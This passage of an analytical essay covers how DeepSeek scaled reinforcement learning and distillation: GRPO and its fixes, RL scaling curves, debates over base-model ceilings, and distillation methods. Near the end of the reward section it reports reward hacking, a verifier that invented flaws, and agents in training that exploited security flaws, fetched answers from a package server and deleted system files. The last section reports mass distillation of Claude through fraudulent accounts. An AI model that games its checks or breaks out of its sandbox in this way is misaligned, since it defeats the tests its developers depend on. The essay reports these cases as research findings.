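The results are also limited evidence that DeepSeek's methods can advance the frontier. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could already handle a million tokens when DeepSeek tested V4 against them, and one of them was more accurate than V4 at that length. More efficient attention helped DeepSeek reach a context length that better-funded competitors already had, as the catch-up view would predict. The test doesn't show whether those competitors had found similar savings or paid for more chips.

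V4.1-Flash has its own risks because it uses approximations that V4 avoided. When a user returns to a saved conversation, the model may have to rebuild the cache for the most recent tokens. An exact rebuild would require processing 128 tokens for each of its 40 layers, or 5,120 in all. The model processes only the last 128, which gives a slightly different result. DeepSeek measured a negligible loss of quality, but warns that this shortcut, or a wrong choice by the indexer, could still cause failures in cases it hasn't tested.

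In its September announcement, DeepSeek (2026) said that the new architecture was designed for larger models and that V4.1-Flash was the smallest of the family. It also said it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until it launched V4.1-Pro. The company was therefore willing to rely on the smaller cache for paying customers, but its published results for cache sharing come from V4.1-Flash, not a larger model.

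## Reinforcement learning with more compute

R1 used little compute for reinforcement learning, so it didn't show how much a developer could gain by using ten or a hundred times as much. Since its release, researchers have fixed several flaws in R1's algorithm, measured how the gains from reinforcement learning grow with compute, and debated whether it teaches a model anything new. DeepSeek has also greatly improved V4 by redoing its post-training.

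### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Shao, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Once a program has given a reward r to each of a group of answers to the same question, the algorithm calculates an advantage for each answer:

A = (r − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the differences from it are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Dividing these by the standard deviation, which is also 0.5, gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the tokens in the two correct answers more likely and those in the two wrong answers less likely. The group's mean replaces PPO's second network, the value network. A drawback is that every token in an answer gets the same advantage, even those in a mistaken step of a correct answer.

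If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, none differs from the group's average and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens often when questions are too hard or too easy. In groups of 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail every attempt in 85% of groups, and one that solves it 95% of the time will succeed at every attempt in 44%. At a success rate of 50%, all 16 attempts get the same result in only about one group in 33,000. Developers therefore need problems near the limit of what the model can do, and new ones as it improves.

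The model that learns from an answer is usually slightly newer than the one that wrote it. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and used them for 16 successive updates, so the model had already changed 15 times before the last one. GRPO allows for this with a ratio,

ρ = the token's probability now ÷ its probability when the model wrote the answer,

and it adjusts the model to increase

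min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

averaged over the tokens. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. If ε is 0.2 and a token in a good answer had a probability of 10%, the algorithm stops pushing once the probability reaches 12%. This prevents one batch of answers from changing the model too much.

R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over thousands of training steps. Part of that gain came in a sudden jump after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score further, to 86.7%.

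### Faults that larger runs exposed

Other teams soon tried to reproduce R1-Zero and found that plain GRPO wasted some of its computation. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids groups with equal rewards by sampling questions until it has filled a batch with groups that contain both right and wrong answers. With a 32-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024 and the full DAPO method reached 50%. The sampling change, which was added last, accounted for eight of the 20 points.

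GRPO's second fault is that it divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens does. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that this trains models to write longer answers when they are wrong. Some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers may therefore have come from the formula rather than from better reasoning. The paper's version, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions that the model nearly always passes or fails. DeepSeek says it computes V4.1-Flash's advantages by subtracting the group's mean and doesn't mention dividing by the standard deviation.

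Clipping is a problem for rare tokens. A word such as "wait" can mark the point where a model notices a mistake, but if its probability is 1%, clipping at 0.2 stops training from raising it past 1.2%. The Chinese company MiniMax found that words like this stopped contributing to training after the first update on a batch. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes the company's fix, CISPO, which limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one but lets every token keep contributing to the update. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO's performance in half as many training steps.

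The last of these faults matters most for models like DeepSeek's. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small update can make the router send the same token to different experts, and the token's probability then jumps for reasons that have nothing to do with the quality of the answer. Zheng, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that about 10% of the chosen experts changed after a single update to one of their models. GSPO replaces the ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole answer,

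ρ = (probability of the answer now ÷ its probability when written)^(1 ÷ number of tokens),

which averages out the jumps. DeepSeek uses another remedy for V4.1-Flash. It records which experts processed each token when the model wrote the answer, and uses the same experts again during the update.

Larger runs also leave most chips idle near the end of each batch if every update has to wait for the longest answer. DeepSeek now lets generation continue across updates for nearly all of its reinforcement learning. It first tried adding new questions a whole batch at a time, which made training oscillate. It then added a question each time a group of answers finished, but slow answers held up their groups. It settled on starting a new question whenever enough answers have finished, whichever groups they belong to.

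As a result, a newer model may finish an answer that an older one began. DeepSeek limits the share of such answers and ignores tokens that are too old. Short answers finish first and dominate the early batches, so DeepSeek can discard some of them.

All of these repairs keep the basic idea of comparing a group of answers. They mostly produce more improvement from the same compute or keep a long run from failing. A developer who had run R1's algorithm unchanged for a hundred times as long would probably have encountered all the problems they fix.

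### How performance grows with compute

In 2025, Epoch AI examined how much further reinforcement learning could be scaled up. OpenAI had said that o3, released four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute, and Epoch thought this figure almost certainly referred to reinforcement learning compute. Epoch expected such jumps to continue only until reinforcement learning took up a large share of a frontier training run. After that, reinforcement learning compute could grow no faster than total training compute, which was rising about fourfold a year.

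By a rough calculation from R1's published GPU hours, its reinforcement learning took less than 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest training runs of the time took more than 10^26, at least 500 times as much. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every four months, it would close a 500-fold gap in about 11 months. The next tenfold increase would then take about 20 months. Epoch thought that progress in reasoning might slow once the gap closed, which it expected perhaps within a year.

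Other reasoning models also used little compute for reinforcement learning. Nvidia used 140,000 H100-hours for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, close to R1's 147,000 H800-hours and less than 1% of the compute used to train its base model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the figure was less than 0.01% of pretraining compute. Epoch cautions against using these two models to infer how much compute o1 or o3 required. Both were first trained on reasoning generated by other models, so they probably needed less reinforcement learning.

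Epoch knew of no rigorous scaling law for reinforcement learning when it wrote this. Later that year, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues supplied one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models on mathematics problems, measured the pass rate on 1,000 similar problems held back from training, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

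R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B).

Here R₀ is the pass rate before training, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

The next table applies the formula to two invented recipes. Both start at 20% and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point at 1,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 50% and reaches its halfway point at 300 GPU-hours.

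| GPU-hours | Pass rate with a 60% ceiling | Pass rate with a 50% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.6% | 27.5% |
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 43.1% |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 49.1% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 49.9% |

The second recipe scores higher up to 1,000 GPU-hours but clearly lower at 10,000. Khatri and colleagues found real cases in which a method that led in small runs fell behind in large ones. With the first recipe, two successive tenfold increases in compute each add about 16 points, and the third adds three. The middle of the curve looks like a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale. This may be why the charts OpenAI and DeepSeek published in the early days of reasoning models showed steady gains with no sign of a limit.

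The team combined the best choices from its experiments, including CISPO, into a recipe called ScaleRL. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. R1-Zero also took about 100,000 GPU-hours, but it was a much larger model trained on older chips. The fitted ceiling was 61%.

Most of the design choices tested, such as how to average the loss and how to normalise advantages, changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling but hardly affected the ceiling. A few did raise it, including calculating the final token probabilities with 32-bit numbers, which raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The higher precision reduces small differences between the probabilities computed by the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. Low precision is one of the main savings in pretraining,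 so developers may have to give up some of that saving during reinforcement learning.

Starting from a larger model also raised the maximum performance that reinforcement learning could reach. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters passed the smaller model's final result using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. This supports the reinvestment view, because a developer who can afford a bigger base model also gets more from each hour of reinforcement learning. The curves give some support to the sufficiency view, since gains on a fixed set of mathematics problems eventually level off, and a run of 100,000 GPU-hours costs a few hundred thousand dollars at the rental price DeepSeek assumed for its own chips.

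A model whose performance levels off when trained on one set of problems may still improve when trained on others. Khatri and colleagues kept the type of problem constant in most of their runs, whereas developers add harder problems and new kinds of task as their models improve. DeepSeek did this with V3.2, whose training data included tasks for agents in more than 1,800 artificial environments. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the post-training budget was more than 10% of pretraining cost and that performance kept improving as the budget grew. Ten percent of V3's original pretraining would be about 266,000 chip-hours, compared with 147,000 for R1. MiniMax used a similar amount of compute for M1, running 512 H800 chips for three weeks at a cost of about $535,000.

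By the end of 2025, DeepSeek and MiniMax had roughly doubled R1's budget, far short of the hundreds of millions of dollars that Amodei had predicted. Both companies had fewer chips than the American laboratories, so their budgets are weak evidence of what those laboratories spent.

### What new post-training added to V4

DeepSeek's 2026 updates separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining unusually well. The company released a preview of V4 in April and an official version of V4-Flash on July 31. It said the architecture had not changed and the improvement came entirely from extensive post-training, according to Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Flash Model as China's AI Race Intensifies* (2026). The model also stayed the same size, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4 Flash API into public beta* (2026).

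DeepSeek (2026) released the official V4-Pro in August and announced "major Agent upgrades" without giving scores. The software company Unsloth hosts a copy of the model's documentation, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, which includes the scores. It describes the model as having the same structure as the preview, plus a module that speeds up text generation. DeepSeek did not explicitly say that only post-training had changed, as it had for V4-Flash, but this is the most likely interpretation.

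| Benchmark | What it tests | V4-Flash, April | V4-Flash, July | V4-Pro, April | V4-Pro, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 7.3 | 54.4 | 12.8 | 62.7 |
| CyberGym | Computer security | 38.7 | 76.7 | 52.7 | 83.3 |
| NL2Repo | Writing whole code projects | 39.4 | 54.2 | 38.5 | 61.5 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Tasks on a command line | 61.8 | 82.7 | 72.1 | 87.9 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | Using many software tools | 49.7 | 70.3 | 55.9 | 74.1 |
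| AutomationBench | Automating office work | 10.8 | 25.1 | 12.8 | 31.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions | 45.1 | 51.5 | 48.2 | 60.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Expert questions | 34.8 | 37.8 | 37.7 | 42.7 |

V4-Pro's score on DeepSWE rose by almost 50 points in under four months. The updated V4-Flash also beat the V4-Pro preview on every benchmark in the table, although V4-Pro used 3.9 times as much pretraining compute. On agent tasks, a few months of better post-training therefore raised scores more than nearly quadrupling pretraining compute did.

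The larger model, V4-Pro, kept its lead over V4-Flash once it too had received new post-training. Across all 11 scores in the documentation, its average lead was 4.9 points in April and 5.6 points after both updates. The lead grew on six scores and shrank on five. If post-training could replace a large base model, the gap should have narrowed. In this case, the benefits of a larger base model and new post-training seem to have added up.

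The gains were also much smaller where the model needed knowledge more than skill at using tools. Without tools, V4-Pro gained five points on Humanity's Last Exam and V4-Flash gained three. DeepSeek treats performance on knowledge tests as largely a result of pretraining.

Part of the rise on DeepSWE could come from how DeepSeek tested the models. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) shows that the company tested the updated V4-Flash on coding with a new harness of its own, a program that gives the model its instructions and tools. The documentation doesn't state which harness the company used for the previews. The effect is probably limited, since V4.1-Flash's scores on DeepSWE ranged only from 65.5% to 74.2% across eight configurations of six harnesses. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* also provides some outside evidence for the improvement. It reports that the updated V4-Flash entered CodeArena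 WebDev, a ranking in which developers choose the better of two models' work, in seventh place.

A more serious limitation is that post-training includes more than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also fine-tunes its models on examples and uses distillation to merge specialist models into one, and it hasn't published the compute for any of these stages. The updates show that changes after pretraining can improve a model a great deal, but not how much improvement came from each million dollars spent on reinforcement learning.

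### More tasks with the same algorithm

DeepSeek used the same post-training sequence for V4.1-Flash as for V4, consisting of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, and introduced no new algorithm. It attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" from post-training to larger, more varied and more checkable sets of tasks. It also increased the number of attempts, and said at the launch that the reinforcement learning had been larger than before.

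Producing enough tasks is a large project. DeepSeek defines a task as a problem, an environment to work in, and a way to check the result. For programming, it starts from difficult sessions recorded by employees and partners, or from popular public code projects. One AI agent checks that the project runs and designs something to build or change, with tests that a correct solution should pass. Another sets up the software and removes any trace of the answer. Several agents then attempt the task, an inspector looks for errors and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes them. DeepSeek also trains the model to write better tasks by rewarding it for ones that are both difficult and correct.

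This addresses Epoch AI's concern that developers might run out of suitable problems, which could cause scaling to stall. It also links the supply of problems to the model's ability, because a better model can write and check harder ones.

The scores of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash kept rising with more reinforcement learning steps, whether it trained with one harness or several. This is the most direct evidence from DeepSeek that more reinforcement learning still improves its models. DeepSeek repeatedly averaged the parameters of models from parallel runs and resumed training from the result, so the number of steps understates the compute used to reach each score. The company has not published enough data to fit an S-shaped curve or estimate how close V4.1-Flash is to a ceiling.

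The finished V4.1-Flash scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, 12 points above V4-Pro, with less than half the pretraining compute. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, which has much longer tasks, it scored 30.0% against V4-Pro's 11.8%. On the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 39.1%, below V4-Pro's 42.7%. V4.1-Flash also had a new architecture and better pretraining data, so its lead did not come from post-training alone. In October, DeepSeek released another version with better reasoning, coding and agent skills, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026).

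Training agents has costs that a FLOP count leaves out. Each attempt needs its own sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can run programs, and training V4.1-Flash required millions of sandboxes at once. DeepSeek raised the number that one machine could hold from about 1,000 to more than 2,500, but every million sandboxes still takes up to 400 machines, in addition to the AI chips. R1's mathematics problems needed only a program to compare final answers, so a small laboratory that could afford R1's reinforcement learning might not be able to afford agent training.

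### Whether the base model sets a ceiling

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned whether this training adds any ability at all, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

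pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A hypothetical base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate on the first problem to 90% but lowers its success rate on the second to zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model is almost certain to solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

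Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models scored higher when k was small, but their base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. The base models were also already fairly likely to produce most of the trained models' successful reasoning. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. The team concluded that current methods make a model find good answers more reliably but narrow the range of problems it can solve.

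If this holds generally, spending more on reinforcement learning can only bring a model closer to a limit set by pretraining. To go further, a developer would need a better base model, which is the expensive part of development.

Some of the base models' successes after many attempts may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that makes hundreds of attempts can reach the right one through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions by hand and found valid reasoning for most of the hard problems they checked. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used another model to check the reasoning on a larger scale. When only attempts with both correct reasoning and a correct answer counted, a model trained with DAPO stayed ahead of its base model on AIME even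 with 1,024 attempts. This result depends on how well the checking model judges reasoning, but it considerably weakens the evidence from AIME.

Nvidia researchers replied that earlier experiments had been too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, which included logic puzzles, science and instruction following as well as mathematics and code. The training took about 16,000 GPU-hours. To keep the model's answers from becoming too uniform, they penalised it for moving too far from a reference copy and periodically replaced that copy with a newer version. The trained model succeeded nearly every time on some puzzles that the original model could not solve however many attempts it made.

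The gains were largest on unfamiliar puzzles, where pretraining had presumably taught the model least. Where the original model was already strong, as in much of mathematics, longer training improved performance at high k only slightly and sometimes reduced it. The experiment used a very small model that had already learned from R1's answers, so its results are weak evidence about a model the size of V4-Pro.

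Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a cleaner test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, so that the functions could not have appeared in the model's pretraining data, and taught the model each one separately. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions then taught the model a new skill, combining functions it already knew, which let it solve problems that combined more than two. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same problems did not teach it this skill.

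*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps explain why the studies disagree. Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained small models from scratch on artificial problems, which let them control exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 when the problems were slightly beyond what pretraining had covered, but not when they were already familiar or far too hard. The model also needed at least a little exposure to a type of problem in pretraining before reinforcement learning could extend its skill there.

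These results suggest that there is a ceiling for a fixed set of familiar problems, but that changing the training problems can raise it. The base model still matters because it determines which problems are within reach at the start. The experiments support DeepSeek's method of generating tasks of suitable difficulty.

The distinction between sharpening an old ability and gaining a new one also matters less for long tasks. If a job has 50 steps and the base model gets each right half the time, it will finish the whole job about once in 10^15 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate for each step to 99%, the model will finish 60% of the time. It can then do a job that was practically impossible for the base model, though the base model could already do each step. V4-Pro's rise on DeepSWE could be mostly improvement of this kind and still be very valuable to people who need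 software.

### Tasks that a program cannot check

Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and programming because a program can check answers or run tests on millions of attempts with little compute. Much valuable work, such as a legal memo or a research plan, has no such test. The usual substitute is a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to predict how much people would like a new answer.

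The trouble is that a model trained against an imperfect judge learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they then trained a language model against an imitation, its true reward followed

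R = d × (α − β × ln d),

where d measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls, even while the imitation's score keeps rising. Larger reward models moved the peak further out. More compute therefore helps only up to a point, which depends on the quality of the judge.

In the final stage of training R1, Guo and colleagues used rewards based on human preferences only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led to reward hacking. A developer therefore can't scale up training with these rewards a hundredfold.

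For V4, DeepSeek replaced this type of reward model, which outputs a single number, with a generative one, which reasons in writing about an answer before scoring it. DeepSeek gives it a rubric listing what a good answer to the task should contain. The model being trained also serves as the reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answering together. DeepSeek says this gave very robust scores and needed only a small set of human annotations.

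The design is attractive for scaling because the judge should improve with the model, and the developer doesn't have to pay for new human ratings each time. But a model that judges its own answers may miss the errors it tends to make. DeepSeek published no comparison showing how long training can continue before the scores stop reflecting quality. There is therefore much less evidence that more compute helps here than in programming.

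Mathematical proofs are an intermediate case, because a program that checks a final number can't tell whether an argument in ordinary language is valid. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a verifier to find the flaws in a proof and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first the verifier could earn its reward by predicting the right score while inventing flaws. The team added a second check on whether the flaws were real, which raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96. They then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs, and also rewarded that model for admitting its own mistakes. With a lot of computation at test time, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This result shows that the method can extend beyond answers that a simple program can check, although proofs have much clearer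 standards than essays or business plans.

Even rewards checked by a program become less reliable as agents improve. During V4.1-Flash's training, DeepSeek often saw agents look for ways around a task, such as exploiting recently disclosed security flaws or getting answers from a software package server. Other agents deleted essential system files. DeepSeek now restricts what each sandbox can access and counts a crash caused by the agent as a failed attempt. In its final tests, it still found agents looking for exploits after it had cut off the internet and removed the code's history. A developer who scales up this training has to keep improving the tests and sandboxes, or some of the extra compute will teach the model to cheat.

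## Training a model on another model's outputs

Reinforcement learning is expensive partly because a model has to find good answers by trial and error. Distillation avoids most of that search by training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek has used it to train small models on R1's reasoning and to combine specialist models into V4. American companies and agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling rivals' models too. On the catch-up view, this would help explain how followers train good models so cheaply.

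### Three kinds of distillation

The simplest method is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's written answers. The teacher answers many questions, the developer usually discards the wrong answers, and the student learns to predict the rest token by token, as in pretraining. This requires only the teacher's text, so anyone who can send questions to a model can do it.

At each position in an answer, the teacher calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but the text shows only the token it picked. A developer can pass on more information by training the student to match all the probabilities, which requires the teacher's weights or a service that reveals its probabilities. Epoch AI notes that "distillation" originally meant this method, although people now use the word for training on text as well.

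With either method, the student learns from texts that the teacher wrote. When it later writes on its own, it makes mistakes that the teacher would not have made, and it has had no practice in recovering from them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer, and the training program compares the probabilities that the two models give at each token. DeepSeek measures the difference with the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

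D(student ‖ teacher) = the sum over all tokens v of p_S(v) × ln(p_S(v) ÷ p_T(v)),

where p_S(v) and p_T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to v as the next token. The divergence is zero if the models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Because the formula weights each token by the student's own probability, training mainly discourages tokens that the student often writes and the teacher seldom would.

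Suppose only two tokens are possible. The student gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.31. A version that needs less compute grades only the token the student wrote, using ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability). The first token gets +0.41 and the second −1.39. Weighted by how often the student writes each token, these grades average −0.31, so both versions push the student in the same direction on average, but the individual grades vary a lot. DeepSeek says this variation often makes training unstable, so for V4 it compares the two models' probabilities across the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

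Both versions identify which parts of the student's answer to change, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same score. For the full comparison, storing 100,000 probabilities for every token would take too much space, so DeepSeek saves the output of each teacher's last layer and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them. It can do this only with models whose weights it has. A company that can only send questions to a rival's model usually has to use written answers instead.

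### R1's smaller students

To pass on R1's reasoning, DeepSeek used the simplest method. It fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 samples and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. (A note in Epoch AI's essay says that the students learned from R1's output probabilities, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes only fine-tuning on samples.)

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Codeforces rating |
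|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1,189 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1,205 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1,481 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1,691 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1,633 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2,029 |
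| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |

Every student scored below R1 on every benchmark, and the gap varied by subject. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 95% as high as R1 on MATH-500 but only 57% as high on LiveCodeBench. The smallest student beat GPT-4o in mathematics but did much worse than GPT-4o in science. However, when DeepSeek took each model's most common answer from 64 attempts, the largest student solved 26 of the 30 AIME problems, the same number as R1.

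The training itself took very little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 samples contain around 4 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, one pass over them with the 32-billion-parameter student takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/4,000 of V3's pretraining compute. That figure excludes the compute Alibaba had used to pretrain the student and DeepSeek had used to develop the teacher.

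DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science.

| 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuned on R1's samples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

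The model trained on R1's outputs scored higher than the one trained with reinforcement learning on all four tests, by more than 25 points on AIME. Flaws in GRPO probably don't explain the gap, since DAPO, which corrects them, reached only 50% on AIME with a model of this size. Small models seem to have trouble discovering long reasoning on their own, although they can learn to imitate it. In earlier trials with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, DeepSeek got no meaningful gains on AIME from reinforcement learning, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

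*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that advancing beyond human intelligence "may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning". The experiment supports the first claim, but supports the second only indirectly, by showing that the small models depended on reasoning that a much larger model had found.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

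The divergence reaches its minimum when student and teacher agree, so perfect distillation from one teacher produces a copy. With several teachers, the student can end up with a combination of abilities that none of them has. V4 learned from more than ten specialists, in fields such as mathematics, programming and agent tasks, by minimising

w_1 × D(student ‖ specialist 1) + w_2 × D(student ‖ specialist 2) + …,

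where each weight w reflects the importance of that specialist. On a mathematics problem the student should follow the mathematics specialist, and on a programming task the programming specialist. DeepSeek had trained every specialist from the same base model and improved it with reinforcement learning in its own field. The new ability therefore came from reinforcement learning, and distillation collected it in one model.

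DeepSeek says this largely avoids the performance loss that often comes from averaging the specialists' weights or training one model on all the fields at once. It gives no scores for the specialists when it describes the merger, so outsiders can't tell whether V4 is as good at mathematics as the mathematics specialist was. This use of distillation can still help the company with the best model in the world, because the teachers are its own models. A company with more compute can also train more specialists, or train each one for longer.

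A student can also pass a single teacher if the training exaggerates what the teacher learned. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) first confirmed that ordinary on-policy distillation produces a near copy, with about the same accuracy and even the same answer length as the teacher. It then added a second term to the grade for each token. In the notation of *ErrOPD* (2026), which studies when students pick up their teachers' errors, the new grade is

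A = [ln p_T − ln p_S] + (λ − 1) × [ln p_T − ln p_B],

where p_B is the token's probability in a frozen copy of the student from before the training. The second bracket is positive for tokens that the teacher writes more often than that copy. If the teacher is the same model after reinforcement learning, the bracket shows what reinforcement learning changed.

Suppose reinforcement learning raised a token's probability from 20% to 40%. Ordinary distillation (λ = 1) trains the student toward 40%, while λ = 1.25 trains it toward about 46%. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, students trained with λ = 1.25 beat their teachers in every setting, across four mathematics and three programming benchmarks. Raising λ to 1.5 sometimes made training unstable and lowered the scores. Because the grade depends on probabilities and not on whether the answer is right, a λ above 1 also strengthens bad habits that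 the teacher acquired in training.

*RISE* (2026) applies the same idea without a separate teacher. When a round of reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters from θ_old to θ_new, the method constructs a teacher with the parameters

θ_old + β × (θ_new − θ_old),

where β is greater than 1, and trains the model to match it token by token. If β is 1.5, a parameter that rose from 0.50 to 0.54 becomes 0.56 in the teacher. In effect, the model learns from a guess at its own future.

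These methods let a student surpass its teacher, which counts against the strictest form of the catch-up view. But they only increase the gains from reinforcement learning and don't replace it, because reinforcement learning still has to find the direction of improvement. They also need the teacher's probabilities, and none of the results shows a small student overtaking a much stronger model from another company. To do that, a follower would probably have to continue with its own reinforcement learning after distillation. Nvidia's ProRL experiment extended the abilities of a small student of R1 this way.

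### How much compute a follower saves

Epoch AI bases its guess of a several-fold saving, probably short of tenfold, on three kinds of model, and describes the evidence as patchy.

The models distilled from R1 show the largest savings. On GPQA, they matched ordinary models pretrained with several times as much compute, and on MATH they matched models pretrained with orders of magnitude more. Epoch doubts such a large difference between two benchmarks and thinks a broader set of tests would show smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. In head-to-head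 votes, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the smaller model does noticeably worse on some benchmarks.

These comparisons measure different things. Training a model of the same size on a sixth of the tokens cuts pretraining compute to a sixth, but we can't infer much about compute from a lower parameter count unless we also know how much data the model was trained on. "Several-fold" is therefore a reasonable interpretation of the evidence rather than a measurement.

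Epoch also gives reasons the saving may be worth less than it appears. Distilled models may do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere, especially on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Very small student models can't store all the knowledge in a large teacher model, and Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller kept the same broad abilities. A lab that trains on another model's outputs also still needs its own training environments and reinforcement learning, because imitation alone doesn't seem to produce reliable reasoning across many kinds of task.

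### The accusations against DeepSeek and other companies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's questions were mostly about reasoning, but it also had Claude grade answers against rubrics, as a reward model does in reinforcement learning.

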